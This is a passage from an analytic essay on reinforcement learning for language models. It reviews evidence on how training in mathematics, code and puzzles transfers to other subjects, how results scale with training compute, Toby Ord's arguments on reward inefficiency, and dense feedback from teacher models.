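On average, accuracy rose by 2.87 points in the subjects a model was trained on and fell by 3.19 points in the others. Models trained on mathematics, code or both gained 11.08 points in mathematics and 5.82 in programming, but lost 0.27 on the knowledge-intensive tests. Models trained only on code improved more in mathematics than in code (15.44 points versus 9.49), but that comparison depends heavily on Absolute Zero's models, which started with very low mathematics scores.

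Individual models varied widely around these averages. The 7-billion-parameter Absolute Zero model lost 23.31 points outside the subject it was trained on, while the 14-billion-parameter version, trained with the same method, gained 24.34. Eight of the 18 models got worse even in their training subject.

The averages are also less broad than they look, because larger tests count for more. In the study's preprint, Hu and colleagues report that the 7-billion-parameter Absolute Zero model gained 39.27 points in mathematics, which it had not trained on, and lost 24.65 on the knowledge-intensive tests. These results average to a loss of 23.31, which means mathematics had only about 2% of the weight. The model therefore counts as a failure of transfer despite its large gain in mathematics.

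Some of the low scores may also have little to do with reasoning. One finance model fell from 3.26% to 1.28% on PubMedQA, a medical test with yes, no or maybe answers. Random guessing would score far higher than either figure, so these models were probably not giving their answers in the format the scoring program required.

A controlled experiment avoids some of these problems. Hu and colleagues trained three copies of one 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO, each on 40,000 problems from a single subject. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

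| Training subject | Same subject | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +3.13 | −1.81 |
| Code | +4.21 | −1.08 |
| Knowledge-intensive reasoning | −3.10 | +0.54 |

The copy trained on mathematics also improved at programming, but both it and the copy trained on code got worse on the knowledge-intensive tests. Knowledge-intensive training helped with mathematics but hurt performance on knowledge-intensive tests. Hu and colleagues attribute this to medicine, law and finance having less in common with each other than mathematics has with code.

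They repeated the mathematics training with DAPO and with a Llama model, and the difference between the trained subject and the others stayed at about 5 points. The Llama model improved by 1.41 points outside mathematics, so training on one subject doesn't always do harm elsewhere. The difference grew as training went on and then levelled off. These results are good evidence that, in small models, short training on mathematics or code alone transfers poorly to law and medicine. They are weaker evidence about large models or long training on many subjects.

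### Training on many generated tasks

Branwen thought more varied training data might produce the generalization that narrow training lacks. Programs that generate puzzles make this easy to try. Stojanovski and colleagues trained separate copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on different categories of Reasoning Gym puzzles and tested each on other categories. These are some of the results.

| Training category | Test category | Before (%) | After (%) |
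|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | Algebra | 23.8 | 52.9 |
| Algorithms | Geometry | 0.8 | 23.2 |
| Games | Algebra | 23.8 | 45.6 |
| Logic | Graph problems | 19.8 | 28.9 |
| Algebra | Games | 8.4 | 9.2 |
| Games | ARC (grid patterns) | 6.5 | 4.3 |

Practice at games helped with algebra far more than practice at algebra helped with games. SPIRAL's models also improved at mathematics after practising poker. Some of the gain may come from learning to present answers properly. The training separately rewarded correct format, and the model's starting score of 0.8% in geometry is low enough to suggest that it was failing at something basic.

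Stojanovski and colleagues trained a model on some tasks in a category and tested it on another task from that category, which they had left out of training. Scores rose in all five categories they tried, by between 2.0 points for cognition puzzles and 11.7 for algebra. The score on the held-out game rose from 0 to 3.3%, which they describe as an entirely new ability. That is about five successes in 150 attempts, from three runs of 50 test problems. A model with a true success rate of up to about 2% could still score zero in 150 attempts, so this one may have had some of the ability already.

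Training on Reasoning Gym's algebra, arithmetic and geometry puzzles raised Qwen's score on MATH, a standard mathematics test, from 48.5% to 58.2%, but raised Llama 3.2 3B's only from 45.1% to 46.2%. On GSM8K, another standard test, both models gained 0.5 points, which is within the margin of error. The experiments with random rewards showed that Qwen models improve on old mathematics tests for reasons that have little to do with the reward, so Llama's small gain is probably the safer guide to how well the training transfers.

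People wrote Reasoning Gym's generators by hand, while *RESYN* (He, Weir and colleagues, 2026) used generators written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model wrote eight generators for each of about 100 topic keywords, every one with its own checker and difficulty setting. It also reviewed the results, and the researchers kept only generators whose problems got harder as the setting rose. They used the remaining 418, roughly half, to produce 16,000 training problems. The filtering seems to matter, because Zeng and colleagues had found it hard to maintain quality without human help.

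He and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on these problems for 400 steps. They started from an instruction-tuned model so that less of any gain would come from better formatting. Big-Bench Hard has 23 kinds of reasoning task, and Big-Bench Extra Hard is a more difficult version.

| Test | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Big-Bench Hard | 65.9 | 75.2 |
| Big-Bench Extra Hard | 11.2 | 14.3 |
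| GSM8K | 82.3 | 91.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 9.8 | 14.0 |

The Big-Bench Hard result isn't a fully independent test, because He and colleagues drew some of their keywords from its problems. They consider leakage unlikely, since each keyword is only one or two words long, but the keywords still steer the training towards the same kinds of task. The gains in mathematics are better evidence of transfer, though the usual caution about Qwen applies.

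In their most useful experiment for the forecasts, they varied the number of generators but kept the number of training problems the same. More generators gave better scores, so variety itself helps, as Branwen expected. However, the improvement was too gradual to be called a sudden change in how the model generalizes.

### Work without a verifier

Logic puzzles, algebra problems and competition mathematics problems all state everything the model needs, reward careful steps and have answers that a program can check. Good evidence supports transfer among them. The legal and medical questions in *Breaking Barriers* cover different subjects and involve looser reasoning, but they also come with answer keys, so they don't test transfer to work that a program can't mark.

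Tasks with a single right answer aren't always easier to mark than tasks with many. Toner's *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026* illustrates this with chemistry and poetry. Whether a particular reaction will produce a substance has a definite answer, but someone has to run the experiment to find it. A poem that must meet certain constraints could take countless forms, but a program can often check the constraints immediately. RLVR therefore suits the poem better than the chemistry, though checking the constraints doesn't measure the poem's quality.

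Several independent groups have found that training models on puzzles improves their mathematics, and that training them on mathematics improves their code. McLaughlin's forecast of no meaningful generalization is therefore wrong if taken literally. It remains mostly untested for personal writing and sound advice, which none of these controlled studies measures. The nearest evidence is the poor result in law, medicine and finance, which somewhat supports the forecast.

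Branwen's more careful forecast about coding and plane tickets has better support, because small models trained on code got worse at questions about law and medicine. Booking tickets is an awkward example, though, because a program can check whether a model booked the right flight, so a developer could add that task to the training.

### Why commercial models can't settle the question

The leading commercial models have improved at many things since 2024, but this doesn't prove that training on mathematics and code transfers widely, because outsiders don't know what else the models were trained on. In 2025, Toner named OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as companies that don't publish their methods.

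Toner illustrates the difficulty with OpenAI's Deep Research, which searches the web and writes reports. OpenAI said it had trained the model with reinforcement learning on new browsing tasks made for the purpose, so what looks like reasoning skill spreading beyond mathematics and code may partly come from direct training. The company may have found a way to grade browsing automatically on a large scale. Or the model may have needed only a little practice at browsing because of its earlier training on mathematics and code. Toner says she isn't sure which explanation is right, and the two have very different implications for transfer.

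Developers can also reward work that no fixed rule can mark. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that RLVR doesn't naturally extend to fields such as law, healthcare and business, and that a common workaround is to have another language model check the answers. Toner expects that companies are trying this wherever they can. If a commercial model gets better at legal analysis, the cause could be transfer from mathematics, direct practice with an AI judge, better data in its original training, or some mixture of these.

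Toner's guess lies between these extremes. She expects automatic marking to spread to some new fields, but to cover only a small share of what people want from AI. She also expects the resulting skill to generalize well enough that a modest set of hand-picked examples will cover many other fields. She doesn't know whether one set would cover something as broad as "be a personal assistant" or whether booking a flight and scheduling a meeting would each need their own.

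A developer could test transfer to other tasks directly by training one of two copies of a large model only on proofs, code and puzzles. People would then compare the two copies' essays, advice and plans without knowing which copy wrote which.

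## How results grow with training compute

Nvidia's ProRL suggested that longer training on more varied problems can let a model solve problems it couldn't solve before. The gain from more training depends on how the developer uses the extra computing power and how much the model can still learn from the problems.

### What a developer can increase

Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, measure the size of a training run in attempts:

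total attempts = problems per step × attempts per problem × training steps.

With 32 problems per step, 16 attempts at each and 1,000 steps, the model makes 512,000 attempts. The developer could get the same number from 128 attempts per problem and 125 steps. Each attempt takes more compute if it is longer or the model is larger. The number of different problems isn't part of this calculation, since a model can go through the same collection many times.

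Cheng, Xie and colleagues used about 120,000 hours of H200 chip time to find the best way to divide a training compute budget. Accuracy rose quickly and then levelled off when the model made few attempts per problem, but kept rising for longer when it made more, so the best number of attempts grew with the budget. On 6,000 fairly easy problems, which the model at first got right in 30 to 60% of attempts, the best number reached about 512, and going as high as 2,048 brought no further gain.

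On 5,000 hard problems, each of which the model initially solved at most once in 16 attempts, the best number of attempts per problem was lower. Many of the extra attempts went to problems the model never solved, and more training steps on the solvable ones helped more.

On easy problems, the extra attempts mainly increased the share that the model solved four times out of four, while on hard problems they increased the share that it solved at least once in four. They also reduced interference, in which learning one problem makes the model worse at another. Even in the easy set, the model's success rate on some problems was near zero at the end of training.

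### When a fixed set of problems stops teaching

Suppose a collection has 1,000 problems. The model solves half of them 40% of the time and the other half once in 10,000 attempts. With 16 attempts per problem, about 501 of the 1,000 groups of attempts contain both successes and failures, or about one useful group for every 32 attempts.

Training then raises the success rate on the first half to 99.9%, while the rate on the second half does not change. Only about 9 of the 1,000 groups are now mixed, so it takes about 1,800 attempts to get one useful group. The model has almost stopped learning, though it still fails half of the collection.

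Developers can avoid some of the wasted computation. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) permanently remove a problem once the model solves it in at least 90% of attempts. When they tested this change by itself, it raised the accuracy training could eventually reach. But it doesn't help with problems the model never solves, and it doesn't supply new problems.

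Training on more problems helps. When Cheng, Xie and colleagues cut the collection from 6,000 problems to 500, the best number of attempts stopped rising at 256. With 512, the model began to overfit, getting better at the training problems and worse at others. *CUA-Gym* (2026) compares training agents to operate a computer on about 1,400, 3,000 and 12,000 automatically checked tasks. Each increase raised the level that training reached, and the run with 12,000 tasks showed no sign of levelling off.

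### An S-shaped curve

Khatri and colleagues wanted to predict the result of a long training run from its early stages. Their experiments used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly with an 8-billion-parameter model and about 53,000 mathematics problems. They kept 1,000 of the problems out of training and measured accuracy on those.

Accuracy rose slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. They describe this with the formula

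R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)ᴮ),

where R is accuracy after an amount of compute C.

- R₀ is the accuracy at the start.
- A is the ceiling, which accuracy approaches with unlimited compute.
- C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain.
- B sets how steep the curve is.

For example, let R₀ be 25%, A 65%, C_mid 4,000 GPU-hours and B 1.7.

| GPU-hours | Accuracy (%) |
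|---|---|
| 1,000 | 28.5 |
| 4,000 | 45.0 |
| 16,000 | 61.5 |
| 64,000 | 64.6 |

Increasing training from 4,000 to 16,000 hours adds 16.5 points, and the next fourfold increase adds only 3. A lower C_mid or a higher B would bring the model close to 65% sooner, but only a higher A would let it exceed 65%.

Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first half of their longest run, which took 100,000 GPU-hours, and used it to predict the rest. The fitted curve had a ceiling of 64.5%, and the second half of the run followed it closely. On a larger model, Llama 4 Scout, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours also predicted the results up to 45,000. Three repeats of a shorter run gave ceilings within about 2 points of each other.

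These predictions are good, but they extend only to two or three times the compute used for fitting. Predicting the effect of doubling compute late in a run is also easier than predicting the whole increase in accuracy, because most of the gain has already happened. Khatri and colleagues left roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours out of the fit because accuracy behaves differently early in training.

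### Ceilings and speed

Several choices appeared to raise the ceiling when Khatri and colleagues tested them one at a time. Numerical precision was the clearest example. The software that writes attempts and the software that updates the model calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer reduced this mismatch and raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%. Replacing the part of the training rule that limits each update also raised the ceiling by a large margin.

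Longer attempts and larger batches slowed early progress but raised the ceiling on accuracy. Raising the limit on attempt length from about 14,000 tokens to 32,000 made the model less accurate at first, for the same compute, but more accurate later. A developer who compares two methods in a short run may therefore choose the wrong one. The larger model also had a much higher ceiling, and it passed the smaller one's accuracy with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute.

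Other choices mainly changed the speed. For example, letting the model keep writing new attempts while the training program updates it leaves fewer chips idle.

The division between the two kinds of choice is less firm than it looks. Khatri and colleagues combined the best options into one method, ScaleRL, then put back one old option at a time. Most of these versions reached nearly the same ceiling as ScaleRL and differed mainly in speed. Even the precision fix made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model in this test, though it still helped the larger one. The first tests lasted only 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours, and some of the methods became unstable beyond that. The ceilings estimated from those tests may therefore partly reflect instability that other changes can also fix.

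Khatri and colleagues found that the number of attempts per problem made almost no difference when the total batch size stayed the same. They tried only 8 to 32 attempts, a small part of the range that Cheng, Xie and colleagues tested, which may explain why the two results seem to conflict.

### Whether the ceiling is visible in advance

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the S-shaped curve, which has a ceiling, with a simpler formula in which every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points, without limit. Both fitted the results almost perfectly over 200 steps of training Qwen3-14B.

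Training then continued to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. A copy of the model trained on mathematics stayed closer to the formula without a ceiling, while a copy trained on mathematics and some coding problems levelled off, as the S-shaped curve predicted. Predictions worked well for mathematics and less well for coding and planning. The paper also cites Meta's report that training scores for its Muse Spark model kept rising linearly with the logarithm of the number of training steps.

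Accuracy can't keep rising in a straight line, because it can't exceed 100%. But these results show that a developer partway up the curve may be unable to tell where accuracy will level off. A forecast from a short run, whether it predicts a stall or rules one out, depends mainly on the choice of formula.

### Scaling on games

These studies concern mathematics and writing code. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) did similar work on two video games, the shooting game Starpilot and the exploration and survival game Craftax. They trained small neural networks from scratch rather than using language models, and the games awarded points throughout play.

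Average points were hard to predict because a new skill could suddenly raise them a lot, so Zheng and colleagues used Elo ratings, as in chess. Two networks played the same levels separately, and whichever scored more points on a level won it. In Starpilot, the fitted rating rose by 241 points for each tenfold increase in compute. A gap of that size means the network with more training should win about 80% of the levels.

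Zheng and colleagues fitted the formula to budgets of up to 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations and tested it at 100 times that budget. The networks rated about 80 points below the prediction in both games, which changes the expected win rate by about 11 percentage points. That is fairly accurate for a hundredfold extrapolation. But in Craftax, the last tenfold increase in budget added about 98 points instead of the expected 224, which may be an early sign of slowing.

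In Craftax, the lead switched twice between a larger and a smaller network as compute grew. The larger network was ahead at one budget, the smaller at three times that budget, and the larger again at nine times. Zheng and colleagues think the networks were learning to enter a dungeon while forgetting how to fight. Replacing one skill with another needs no extra capacity, and the smaller network could play more of the game for the same compute. The researchers doubt that one scaling law holds for all games. A long text adventure that rewards only winning could behave quite differently from either of these games.

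### How little information a reward carries

Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, has made two arguments that this kind of training scales poorly. The first is in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025).

Ord estimates that a model training on existing text can learn about 3 bits from each token, once it can guess most of them. A pass-or-fail reward gives at most one bit per attempt. Reasoning on a hard mathematics problem takes more than 10,000 tokens, and Ord guesses that an agent working on a long software task writes about a million. Ordinary text therefore offers about 30,000 times as much information per token as the mathematics problem and 3 million times as much as the software task.

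The arithmetic is sound, but it measures the amount of information available, not its usefulness. In the experiment by Cheng, Huang and colleagues, each of the 200 steps had 512 problems with 16 attempts each, about 1.6 million attempts in all. All the rewards together could hold at most 1.6 million bits, or about 200 kilobytes, less than an ordinary phone photo. Yet the model got better at mathematics. A base model has already learned many methods, and a few bits can be enough to teach it which ones to use.

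Ord accepts much of this. He notes that a model may not absorb everything in ordinary text, that partial credit can provide more than one bit, and that the exact wording of a hasty online comment is worth very little. He guesses that outcome rewards can still produce great skill in the areas a developer trains on, but will bring fewer unexpected improvements elsewhere. That would fit the poor transfer from mathematics to law and medicine in small models.

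Critics pointed out that if reinforcement learning were always 30,000 times less efficient, it would need more compute to start with, but each further tenfold increase could still help as much as it does in ordinary training. For the returns to worsen, efficiency has to fall as training goes on. Longer attempts can cause this. While DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the average length of an attempt grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. If that continues, total compute grows with the square of the number of steps, so 100 times the compute allows only 10 times as many steps. Ord agreed that low information alone doesn't explain the slope.

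### The 10,000-fold estimate

The second argument uses OpenAI's charts. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord compares how much a reasoning model's score on the AIME improves with more reinforcement learning and with more computation while answering. The last column below extends each line to a rise in score from 20% to 80%.

| What increased | Increase | Change in accuracy (%) | Points per tenfold increase | Increase needed for 20% to 80% |
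|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computation while answering, o1 | 100 times | 20 to 80 | 30 | 100 times |
| Training, o1 | 100 times | 33 to 66 | 16.5 | About 4,300 times |
| Training, o1 and o3 | 10,000 times | 26 to 88 | 15.5 | About 7,400 times |

Ord rounds the slope for training to half the slope for answering, which gives 10,000 times as much training compute. The exact figure depends on points read off a chart, but the pattern is clear in both training curves.

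Scaling up reinforcement learning added little to total training compute at first because it started from almost nothing. Khatri and colleagues report that DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours for R1-Zero's reinforcement learning, 3.75% of the compute for its earlier training. At that level, ten times as much reinforcement learning raises total compute by about a third. Once the two stages use equal compute, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. xAI's chart for Grok 4 suggested that the company had reached that point in July 2025. Ord expected that other companies might increase reinforcement learning another 10 or 100 times after GPT-5 before they ran out of gains that added little to total compute.

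He also estimates that a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a million times more reinforcement learning. This estimate is much weaker because it multiplies two rough conversions. The first equates 1,000 times more computation while answering with 100 times more ordinary training, and the second comes from the AIME charts.

Even the 10,000-fold estimate holds only if other models, tasks and training methods behave like o1 and o3 did on one competition. They may not, because in the ScaleRL experiments better methods changed both how fast results improved and how high they could go, and a larger model needed far less reinforcement learning. Some of the poor returns may also have come from practising too often on the same problems, because when reinforcement learning was cheap, companies could increase compute faster than they could write good problems. One critic expected the returns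 to improve as companies spend more on problems, and the experiments with 500 and 6,000 problems, and with computer tasks, support that.

Another objection is that training compute and the compute used to answer a question aren't interchangeable, because without the training a model may never reach the same level however long it works on its answer. Ord agrees that reinforcement learning lets a model make good use of longer reasoning, about 30 times longer in an early example from Anthropic. But he argues that most of the improvement then comes from the longer reasoning, which a company has to pay for every time someone uses the model.

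### Progress since the estimate

Capabilities kept rising quickly after Ord made these arguments. One sign is the increase in METR's time horizon, which is measured in human working time. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative essay gives about 1.5 hours for o3, while METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

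Ord allowed for another jump or two, so these gains count against people who expected progress to stop in 2025, but not against him. Companies don't publish how much reinforcement learning their newer models received, and the gains could also come from better ordinary training, better software around the model or more computation per task. Some recent results, such as GPT-6 Astra's solution to Erdős problem 1, took a lot of computation at answer time. So the evidence doesn't refute Ord's view of where the gains come from, but it shows that poor returns on one kind of compute needn't slow progress overall.

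### Denser feedback from a teacher

Noosphere89 predicted that AIs with denser feedback would win long before sparse rewards became competitive. On-policy distillation is one way to get denser feedback. The model in training, the student, writes its own attempt. A stronger model, the teacher, then calculates the probability it would have assigned to each token in that attempt. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

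An attempt of 8,000 tokens then gives the student 8,000 corrections instead of one result. If the mistake is in line 3, the correction falls mostly on line 3, while GRPO gives every line the same advantage. The student also trains on its own mistakes, which it can't do by imitating the teacher's finished solutions. And it can learn from a problem even if every attempt at it fails.

All this depends on having a teacher that is better at the task. The student learns to write what the teacher would have written, right or wrong, so the method does little to make it better than the teacher. There may be no useful teacher for a theorem that no model can prove. The developer also has to pay to run the teacher on every attempt, and someone has to train the teacher first.

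Dense and sparse feedback can work together, as they did in DeepSeek's models. R1 developed much of its reasoning through sparse outcome rewards, and smaller models then received dense feedback by learning from its written solutions one token at a time. Dense feedback usually takes less compute when a good example or teacher exists, which is consistent with Noosphere89's argument. But sparse rewards helped to create the teacher, so the prediction's underlying assumption that the two are rivals was wrong.

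A program can supply some kinds of dense feedback without a teacher. Execution traces greatly improved predictions of code output, but rewarding individual Lean tactics added only about a point in Kim and Yun's experiment. Unlike a trace, which shows exactly what comes next, Lean can only confirm that a step is valid.

### Task length and the wait for a reward

Noosphere89's original objection concerned goals that take one to ten years. A year of full-time work is about 2,000 hours, or 125 times the 16 hours that METR can still measure, so reaching a year would take about seven more doublings. That would take about four years at METR's earlier estimate of one doubling every seven months, which the Oxford Martin essay uses. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, which would shorten the wait to about 20 months. Either trend may end before then.

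METR's horizon measures how long a task takes a person, whereas the delay before a training reward is the time the model takes to finish its attempt plus the time the verifier takes to check it. A model that writes 100 tokens a second finishes a million-token attempt in under three hours, whether the same work would take a person a day or a month.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative essay quotes the writer Steve Newman's worry that a model training on month-long projects would get one bit of learning per month. That holds for a single copy if the project takes the model a month, as a crop trial or a new business would, because the model has to wait for real-world results. Running many copies would produce more results but wouldn't shorten the wait. Proofs, text games and short programs involve no such wait, so longer tasks of these kinds mainly use more tokens per reward.
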